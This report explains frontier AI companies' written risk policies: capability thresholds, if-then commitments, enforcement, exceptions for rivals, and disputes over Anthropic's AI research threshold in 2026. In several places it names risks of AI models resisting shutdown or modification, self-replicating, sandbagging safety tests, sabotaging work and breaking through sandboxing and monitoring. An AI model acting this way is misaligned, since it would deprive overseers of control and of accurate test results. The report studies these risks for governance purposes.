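# Written risk policies at AI developers: what they contain, how they are enforced and who answers for them

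## What written AI risk policies are and where they came from

A frontier safety policy is a document in which an AI company states which severe risks it tests its models for, what it will do when a test reveals a dangerous ability, and who decides. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is called the Frontier Safety Framework.

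The companies in question are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability. The commitments that companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 define frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". (The full text is in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).) Because that threshold moves with the most advanced models, a company can drop out of scope by falling behind.

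Anthropic limited its first policy to catastrophic risks, cases where a model "directly causes large scale devastation". METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that three dangers come up most often. A model might help someone build a biological weapon or, in many companies' policies, a chemical one. It might automate or strengthen cyberattacks, for instance on critical infrastructure. Or it might do AI research at the level of a human expert, which could bring on the other abilities faster than anyone had prepared for. Several policies also cover loss of control. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's version of that risk, in which a misaligned model, one with goals its makers did not intend, interferes with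 its operators' ability to direct, modify or shut it down.

The lists differ slightly. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion out of the framework and into the company's other rules. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework five months later.

### The if-then commitment

Most policies centre on a promise that if a model can do X, the company will have safeguard Y in place before continuing. In 2023, Anthropic described its scheme as having "an if-then structure".

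The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through the example of a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, allowing many more people to make one. The company first names a tripwire, which here is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. It then sets conditions for handling a model with that ability. It may offer the model only in settings where even a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and it may store the model only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests. If the company cannot meet these conditions, it does not deploy or store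 the model until it can. In practice, that means pausing development as the model approaches the tripwire.

It is harder to tell whether a model has reached a tripwire than to define one. The direct test would be to give novices the model and basic equipment and see whether they produced a weapon, but nobody can responsibly run it. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions on biology and chemistry. A poor score is fair evidence that the model is far from the tripwire, provided the testers tried hard to get its best performance, but a good score doesn't show whether the model has reached it. A company can allow for this uncertainty with a buffer, requiring the safeguards once tests suggest the model is near the tripwire.

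Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect dangerous abilities soon and people who expect them late or never can sign the same promise, which requires little beyond testing until the ability appears. METR also makes this case in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), but on the condition that the tests are accurate, and it conceded that the science behind them was very new. Because cautious companies might stop while careless ones carried on, METR also suggested an escape clause. In some scenarios, a developer could keep going if it judged its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other ways of preventing it. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

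Competition has since weakened the promise. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, has outside experts grade AI companies. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic did so when it fully rewrote its policy in February 2026.

### What most policies contain

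METR found nine recurring elements in the twelve policies as they stood in December 2025.

| Element | What the company writes down | Policies with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | The level of ability at which a risk becomes severe and new safeguards fall due | 9 |
| Security of model weights | How it will keep outsiders from copying the model | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Measures against misuse, such as refusals, monitoring and limits on access | 12 |
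| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will hold back a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building | 8 |
| Full elicitation | An intention to test in a way that brings out all the model can do | 7 |
| Timing of tests | When and how often it tests | 9 |
| Accountability | Who oversees whether it carries out the policy | 12 |
| Updates | How it will revise the text | 12 |

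The counts record only whether an element is present, so a weak version counts as much as a strong one. By METR's count, Cohere, Naver and Nvidia have deployment safeguards but no capability thresholds, so their policies don't define which capabilities would trigger the safeguards, the "if" half of the promise. Elicitation has the lowest count, and a model will look safer than it is if the company makes little effort to bring out its capabilities in testing.

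Companies publish several other documents that are easy to confuse with the policy. A system card describes the tests and safeguards for a single model and is released with it. A risk report gives the developer's judgement of the risk from all the models it has in use; Anthropic introduced these with its 2026 policy rewrite. A usage policy sets rules for customers, not the developer, such as OpenAI's limits on using its tools for political campaigning. In a compliance framework, a developer explains how it meets a particular law. OpenAI (2026) published one in May for California and EU rules and kept the Preparedness Framework, which includes practices beyond what the law requires, as the foundation.

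A case from February 2026 shows how the documents fit together, and why the policy alone is not enough to check a company's conduct. Anthropic's policy then had a threshold for AI research ability. If a model crossed it, the company had to make a written case about the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it was becoming difficult to rule out the threshold with confidence, but it decided that the model had not crossed it. Anthropic still published a separate report on the model's sabotage risk, because it had promised one, outside the policy, when it launched the previous model.

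### From one company's policy to a legal duty

The idea came from METR, then called ARC Evals, which Anthropic credited when it adopted its policy on 19 September 2023. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Level 1 covered systems that pose no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Level 2 covered the chatbots of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave no more practical help than a search engine. A model at level 3 would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show some ability to act autonomously. Anthropic left level 4 undefined and promised to write the safeguards for it before reaching level 3. Anthropic's board approved the policy and had to approve any change, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of the board.

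METR set out its own general proposal a week later. It asked developers to cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Most of METR's nine later elements subdivide those headings.

OpenAI followed in December 2023. It graded models from "low" to "critical" in four risk categories and would deploy only those that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place. It could continue developing a model that scored "high" but not release it. In April 2025 OpenAI cut the scale to two thresholds, High and Critical. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's first version on 17 May 2024. This version was looser. It described dangerous capability levels and a range of safeguards but, as the Carnegie Endowment pointed out, let the company decide case by case which safeguards to apply at each level.

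Four days later, at the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu among the sixteen. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately mitigated it. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep a risk below its threshold.

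The AGORA copy of the text has a single clause on responsibility inside the company. Signatories are to keep their commitments by "developing and continuously reviewing internal accountability and governance frameworks" and by "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to do so". The clause doesn't specify which roles there should be, how senior they should be, or whether people may check their own decisions. The only commitment on outside scrutiny is to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and others take part, and there is no penalty for breaking any of the commitments.

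MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments in February 2025, bringing the number of signatories to twenty. By March, METR had counted twelve published policies. Few of the people behind the idea had expected voluntary commitments to be enough. METR wrote in 2023 that they would be insufficient, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said when the Seoul commitments were announced that regulation would obviously have to accompany them. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework, and the EU's Code of Practice has a similar requirement for its signatories.

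The policies have kept changing. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, the newest being 3.4, so anyone citing a commitment also needs to give the version.

### Who publishes a policy

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with a policy as of late 2025. All twelve are Seoul signatories, so eight of the twenty signatories had not published a comparable document by then. The bottom row below adds two large Chinese developers that did not sign.

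| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed at Seoul or later, policy published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Signed, published something narrower or different | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on devices) |
| Signed, no policy | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu (now Z.ai) |
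| Did not sign, no policy | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek |

The Future of Life Institute found little change among the largest developers by 3 June 2026, when it stopped collecting evidence. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had current frameworks. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had none, and the institute told Mistral to publish a full one. The Future of Life Institute (2025) had earlier checked whether the five companies with frameworks had carried them out. It rated two as having substantially done so, based on their own survey answers, and one as still in progress. It could not tell for the other two.

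AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* concluded that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, though it called compliance patchy worldwide. Seventeen Chinese companies endorsed a separate, domestic set of safety commitments, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The fullest Chinese framework comes from Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports tests of models in seven risk areas against "red lines", which mark intolerable outcomes, and "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings. Chinese developers also work under binding national rules, and the Future of Life Institute gave its graders a guide to those rules so that they would not judge the companies by Western habits of self-regulation alone. The graders still described leaving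 everything to government guidance as "complete passivity" towards the most extreme risks.

A company without a policy may still take precautions. In August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The same month, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing, had reached its Critical threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, so outsiders knew what the company had committed to and could ask whether it had followed through. Z.ai's delay may have been just as sensible, but outsiders had no published rule for judging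 whether two weeks was enough.

### Enforcement, audit and accountability

Enforcement is making someone comply, audit is checking whether they did, and accountability is having someone answer for the result. People often use the three words as if they meant the same thing.

Suppose a company has promised not to release a model with dangerous biological knowledge until its misuse filters meet a stated standard. A regulator that can fine the company, or a board that can block the launch, enforces the promise. An outside reviewer audits it by reading the test records to see whether the filters met the standard. The executive who approved the release is accountable, which means they must explain the decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong. Enforcement, auditing and accountability can each exist without the others. An auditor may find a breach that nobody has the power to correct,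 and a regulator may fine a company in which no individual was responsible for the decision. If nobody checks the accountable executive's work, the only report on whether it succeeded comes from the executive.

The policies tend not to separate the three. METR's 2023 proposal used the single heading of accountability for carrying out the commitments, letting others verify them, inviting outside criticism and controlling changes to the text. METR later found an accountability element in all twelve policies, but it counted mere intentions to set up oversight, so the count doesn't show which companies have an auditor or a named person in charge. The EU's Code of Practice is more exact. In the wording that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, supporting and monitoring each systemic risk, and must separately assign responsibility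 for assurance, meaning independent checking.

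## Choosing the risks and setting the thresholds

A company writing a risk policy has to decide which risks to cover and how capable a model must be before the commitments on each risk apply. If it sets that threshold too low, it spends money and staff on guarding harmless models, and if it sets it too high, models become dangerous before the safeguards are in place.

### Which risks to cover

OpenAI has published the criteria it uses. It makes a capability a "Tracked Category", which it tests for and prepares safeguards against, if the risk meets all five:

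- Plausible: OpenAI can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: it can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
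- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can put it right.

In the April 2025 version of the framework, three categories qualify: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

A serious danger can fail the second criterion because nobody has built a good test for it. OpenAI therefore keeps a second list of "Research Categories", for which it is developing tests and descriptions of how the harm would come about. The list includes nuclear and radiological threats, a model's ability to replicate itself and resist shutdown, and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in safety tests. OpenAI used the criteria to split its former category for model autonomy. Self-improvement became a Tracked Category, while self-replication and long-range autonomy became Research Categories because OpenAI thought its account of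 those threats was still immature.

The fourth criterion needs a fixed date for comparison. If a company compared each new model with the models already on sale, every release would seem to add little, even if the total change since 2021 was large.

How severe a harm must be to count strongly affects which risks a policy covers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the newest version in December. It uses "catastrophic" for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", a far higher bar than OpenAI's. Anthropic sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but not for cyberattacks. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called the omission odd, understanding the argument that a cyberattack might not be catastrophic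 enough on its own but thinking Anthropic had to deal with the risk in practice. OpenAI gives a reason for tracking cyber ability that doesn't depend on the size of any one attack. It says a model that could act on its own for long periods and break through OpenAI's sandboxing and monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk.

### Where Anthropic and OpenAI draw the lines

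OpenAI sets two levels in each category. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. A Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Anthropic sets separate thresholds for known and novel weapons, and one threshold for each other risk.

| Risk | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, High (April 2025) | OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) |
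|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Known weapons: significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use them. Novel weapons: stands in for the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with 2021 tools | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without a human |
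| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Builds working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without a human, or plans and runs novel attacks from a bare goal |
| Automated AI research | Could replace all research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, probably because of automation | Equals giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of improvement in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months |
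| Misaligned AI | Relied on and trusted with enough access that sabotage with catastrophic results is plausible | No threshold; related abilities are on the research list | No threshold; related abilities are on the research list |

Anthropic and OpenAI set similar thresholds for biology. Both ask first whether a model helps people with little training make known weapons, and then whether it makes new ones possible. Their thresholds for AI research are far apart. A company whose progress had sped up threefold through automation could be past Anthropic's threshold but still well short of the fivefold speed-up at OpenAI's Critical level. Outsiders can therefore infer little from the word "threshold" about how alarmed a company would be at a given pace of progress.

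### Capability, harm or probability

A company can set a threshold on what a model is able to do, on how much harm would follow, or on how likely that harm is. For biological weapons, a model might cross a capability threshold if it can guide a science graduate through making a known agent. It might cross a harm threshold if releasing it could lead to thousands of deaths, and a probability threshold if release would push the yearly chance of such an attack above, say, 1 in 10,000. The public has most reason to care about the probability threshold, but the company can test only the capability threshold before release.

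OpenAI uses harm to choose its categories and capability to set the lines within them, but other developers have combined the two approaches differently. In the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind set its levels for weapons and cyberattacks at the point where a model's help would add to expected harm on a severe scale. For AI research, it had one level for substantially accelerating progress compared with historical rates and another for fully automating any Google team that works on improving AI. Meta's February 2025 framework, which partly inspired OpenAI's five criteria, started from catastrophic outcomes in biology and cybersecurity and worked back to the scenarios that could cause them. A model would reach its top threshold if it uniquely enabled one of those scenarios. The framework had no threshold for AI research.

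xAI, now part of SpaceX, did set a number in August 2025. Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries in testing. That is a limit on how often refusals fail, and it leaves open how much damage a single answer could do.

Few policies limit the probability of catastrophe itself. OpenAI puts figures on the size of a severe harm but requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues, for example, that expected harm from known misalignment "is low" and that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is "very unlikely".

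One reason is the lack of a track record. Nuclear regulators can set limits on the yearly chance of damage to a reactor core because decades of operation have given them failure rates for pumps, valves and whole plants. Nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted attacks, so a company would have to build its figure from guesses. Suppose it capped the yearly risk of an attack at 1 in 10,000. It would need to estimate how many people would try, how likely the model was to get them past the steps where they would otherwise fail, and how often its filters would miss them, then multiply the three estimates. If each could be three times too low, the product could be 27 times too low. The company couldn't tell whether a calculated risk of 1 in 100,000 was within its limit, because the true risk might be about 1 in 3,700.

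Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer between the models it had tested and the next danger level, so that a model could not cross that level between tests. In October 2024 the company replaced the figure with a general requirement to estimate how further scaling would change a model's abilities, saying that the science of testing was not mature enough to support a precise buffer.

A company can hardly breach a promise to keep risk "low" if it doesn't put a number on "low". Anthropic's present approach asks developers for a strong argument that a model is safe, and the company concedes that this has the same weakness, since people may differ widely on what counts as good risk assessment. In February 2026, Anthropic found that its own capability threshold was no firmer, although such thresholds are supposed to be.

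### The judgement on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic introduced a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two the following March. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the upper level if it could dramatically accelerate effective scaling, the combined growth in computing power and in how efficiently algorithms use it. Reaching the lower level triggered the requirement for a written case about misaligned goals.

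When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, its automated tests could no longer show whether the model had crossed the threshold, because it scored near the top on most of them. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff instead. According to the Opus 4.6 system card, none of the 16 participants believed that better tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that such assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

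Sixteen employees are a small sample, and their employer would have had to do extra work if they had said yes. The question was also loosely worded. Anthropic had not settled in advance whether a model would count as a replacement if it wrote code faster than any junior researcher but failed to notice that an experiment had gone wrong, so two people could agree on everything the model did and still answer differently.

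Anthropic instead published a sabotage risk report, which covered largely the same material as the case the threshold would have required. METR (2026) reviewed the report in March and found that it generally presented its evidence clearly.

METR was less satisfied with Anthropic's separate claim, in its February 2026 Risk Report, that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim and that the staff survey was weak evidence. METR was assessing the argument for the claim, which could still be correct.

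### Redrawing the research threshold

Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 decision, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It moved the requirement to argue that a model would not pursue misaligned goals to a separate threshold, which depends on how heavily people rely on AI systems and how much access those systems have. The new research threshold is well above the entry-level one, and under version 3.4 there are two ways to reach it.

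The first is substitution, which means Anthropic's models would have to be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic defines this as within a factor of five of what the staff cost. If the staff cost $1 billion a year, models that did the same work for up to $5 billion would qualify.

The second is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which has several conditions:

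- Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities.
- The rate is double both what the company would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest pace it has seen without them over at least three model generations.
- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
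- If the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate further.

Doubling the rate of progress here means fitting two years of progress into one, which squares the yearly multiple. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective scale-up is 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, it would be 9 × 9 = 81, not 18.

If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of 27 (81 ÷ 3), so AI would have to help researchers make three years of normal algorithmic progress in one. Making researchers faster does not speed up discovery by the same amount, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), which Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in a personal capacity, uses a simple model in which labour and experimental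 computing power matter equally. In that model, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling that speed takes nine times the labour. After allowing for uncertainty, Cotra put the requirement at four to nine times, and at perhaps ten once the easiest discoveries have been made. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

Version 3.0 did not make clear which quantity had to double. It said that AI would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which some readers could take to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic acknowledged this in April when it issued version 3.1, which specified overall progress, and described the edit as a clarification. Doubling the pace of overall progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. In Cotra's simple model, doubling productivity would make algorithmic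 progress about 1.4 times as fast and, with computing power growing as before, overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

Under the July revision, version 3.4, AI does not meet the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown in research. For example, if a shortage of good ideas would have halved the pace of research, AI tools that restored the old pace would have doubled progress compared with a world without AI, but observed progress would be unchanged. Anthropic excluded this case because the forces slowing research might continue to cancel out the help from AI. It wanted the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of better AI, and admitted that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

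The reasoning is sound if the worry is runaway speed. But Anthropic has also warned, in a filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), that it "may lose visibility" into processes that people then struggle to understand and control. That danger grows as AI does more of the work, even if progress isn't speeding up. Under version 3.4, a company could hand most of its research to AI at a steady pace and stay below the research threshold until the models could replace everyone.

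### Applying the new line in November 2026

It was soon hard to tell whether Anthropic's models had crossed the redefined threshold. In its August Risk Report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner reported that METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

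A second METR study, published the same day, estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times. An estimate that wide cannot establish whether the rate has doubled, however exactly the policy defines doubling. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the public figures come largely from an index of model capabilities, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Cotra, who had not seen the redacted material, read the public findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

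On 9 November, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, in a filing with the US securities regulator for its planned share sale, it said that the company had met the threshold. It based that decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". Zinner points out that the statements are compatible, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

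Anthropic could decide this way because its definition covers an expected doubling as well as an observed one. The wording is reasonable because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is done, so a company that waited for them would act late. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement, and Anthropic did not state in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

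## Writing and applying the rule for what happens at a threshold

An if-then commitment depends on the rule that turns a test result into an obligation. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes an early version, in which developers would be prepared to pause if the mitigations they had promised for a threshold were missing.

Whoever drafts the rule must decide what triggers it, which could be a test score, a formal finding or a doubt that the testers cannot dismiss. They must also state which safeguards the company then has to put in place, what happens to the model in the meantime, and what evidence would let work resume. Published policies differ most in how they describe the safeguards, and that wording largely determines whether anyone outside the company could show that the company broke its promise.

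### From listed safeguards to statements of intent

The table runs from the most binding wording to the least.

| Kind of clause | Wording in use | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Listed safeguards | OpenAI, on security for High models: "We will require the following practices" | Whether each item exists, given access to the company or an auditor's report |
| Sufficient safeguards | OpenAI, before release: safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Whether OpenAI made the judgement and gave reasons |
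| A case for safety | Anthropic, for the whole industry: "a strong argument" | Whether the published reasoning holds up |
| A target | Anthropic, on its safety roadmap: "public goals" | Whether the company met the target or lowered it |
| An intention | Anthropic, on known biological weapons: "expect to continuously meet" its recommendation | Only whether things turned out as expected |

Lists of controls are the easiest to audit. OpenAI's security practices for High models include multi-factor authentication, round-the-clock staff to respond to incidents, and regular third-party audits, so a reviewer with access can check whether each is in place. (OpenAI weakens the promise a little by introducing the appendix as illustrative.) But a company can tick every item and still be unsafe, because attackers adapt and lists go out of date. Anthropic used to define its safety levels by lists of controls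 and now considers this "overly rigid" for future models. It kept something close to a list for known chemical and biological weapons, where it promises to maintain or improve its existing protections. These include bug bounties, controls on who may bypass its misuse filters, and filters at least as robust as its first generation, so removing the filters would clearly break the promise.

A list of required safeguards is strongest when the company also promises to stop work until all of them are in place. At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but its framework doesn't specify any.

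OpenAI's framework sets out a fairly detailed procedure for deciding whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk. OpenAI identifies the ways a model could plausibly lead to severe harm, chooses safeguards against each, and sets a method and a pass mark for measuring how well each safeguard works. Staff report the results with an estimate of the residual risk (the risk left after safeguards). An internal Safety Advisory Group then recommends release, asks for more testing, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes alternatives. The framework doesn't set an overall level of residual risk that would count as too high, so a company whose filters stopped 99% of dangerous requests and one whose filters stopped 90% could both call the risk sufficiently minimised. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, concluded for this reason that the framework "isn't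 much of a commitment".

Anthropic's "strong argument" standard is one of its recommendations for all frontier developers, which it says it cannot commit to following on its own. It does commit to publishing its reasoning. Every three to six months it must release a Risk Report that states whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, whether its safeguards meet the recommended standard, and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. Outsiders can find specific faults in an argument like this, as METR did with the section on automated research, which they can't do with a bare statement that safeguards are sufficient. But a poor argument doesn't breach the policy, and the company can carry on while people dispute it. In August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that following the safeguards in its 186-page report would make a pause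 on its most capable models unnecessary.

Public goals can be easier to check than a "strong argument", even though they bind the company less. One of Anthropic's goals is for its own testers to outdo all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined at finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Anyone with both sets of results could tell whether the company had succeeded. Anthropic grades itself in public, and the only penalty for missing a goal is embarrassment. It says it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal just because it is failing to reach it.

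A single row of Anthropic's table can contain several of these wordings. For known weapons, Anthropic says that it "will maintain" its present protections, that it "expects" to meet the recommended standard but "cannot make guarantees", and that a frontier developer "should" make a strong argument. Only the first is a commitment, so a reader judging the policy has to check the verb in each sentence and whom it binds.

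### Exceptions for what rivals do

Several policies let a company relax its rule because of what other developers are doing. The usual justification is marginal risk, meaning that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose the same danger.

OpenAI has a clause for the case where another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability, on three conditions:

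- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The public acknowledgement is the only condition an outsider can readily check. The third condition is weak when it matters most, because if the rival has no safeguards, even a minimal filter would be more protective. OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models among other factors, and OpenAI doesn't have to disclose how much weight that risk received.

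Anthropic's rule is procedural and applies when the company judges the risk from AI systems like its own to be high across the industry and justifies going ahead partly on marginal risk. The Risk Report must then also cover how Anthropic's models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected the decision, what benefits come from continuing, and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust as well as from the executives who normally approve it. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. These steps make the argument visible but don't limit how much risk Anthropic can use it to justify.

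Anthropic has a separate set of commitments that depend on its competitors' position. In this table, "highly capable" describes a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research.

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic must do | What it need not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the lead | Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, delaying development and deployment as needed | Keep waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
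| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying until it can | Delay if one of those competitors falls short |
| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Delay anything |

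The uncertainty about the research threshold also affects the first two scenarios. In November, Anthropic told the securities regulator that the company had met the threshold, although it had just found that its newest model had not. It is therefore arguable whether Anthropic "will imminently develop" a highly capable model. It is even harder to get clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, because companies seldom reveal what they are training. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies.

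Anthropic's two commitments to delay apply when one company is alone at the frontier or when every company near the frontier is careful. They don't cover the case in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is the case Anthropic had in mind when it gave up its unilateral commitments. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" outside the listed scenarios, but that is a statement of intent, not a commitment.

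Anthropic defends such clauses with an argument like the one METR made for the escape clause it suggested in 2023, that a careful company may stop while careless ones carry on. Anthropic adds that the least careful would then set the pace, and that the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the newest models. OpenAI took a similar view in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, where it called for collective action among developers combined with government measures that change their incentives. A more practical argument is that a company with no written exception may break the rule under pressure or rewrite it in a hurry, whereas with one, outsiders at least know what explanation to expect.

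Critics can reply that these clauses excuse almost anything. Suppose, for example, that three companies each have an equally dangerous model with poor safeguards. The yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% if none of them releases its model, 5% if one does, 5.5% if two do, and 5.8% if all three do. Each company assumes the other two will release, and correctly finds that its own release would then add only 0.3 percentage points. All three release, the risk rises by 4.8 percentage points, and none of them accepts responsibility for that increase.

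OpenAI guards against this when it chooses which risks to track, by comparing models with the tools available in 2021. But its marginal risk clause brings the moving comparison back when it decides on safeguards. The marginal risk argument is most persuasive when a rival's model is already freely available, matches the new one in ability, and can't be withdrawn. It is much weaker when the rival's model is only expected. OpenAI's clause requires a confirmed case, while Anthropic's procedure also allows comparisons with future models. A drafter could narrow the exception by limiting it to comparisons with models already released and setting a minimum level of safeguards that applies whatever rivals do.

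### OpenAI's decision on Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI's halt clause had its first test in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* says most of the framework dates to 2023, but the wording that applied to Astra was from April 2025.

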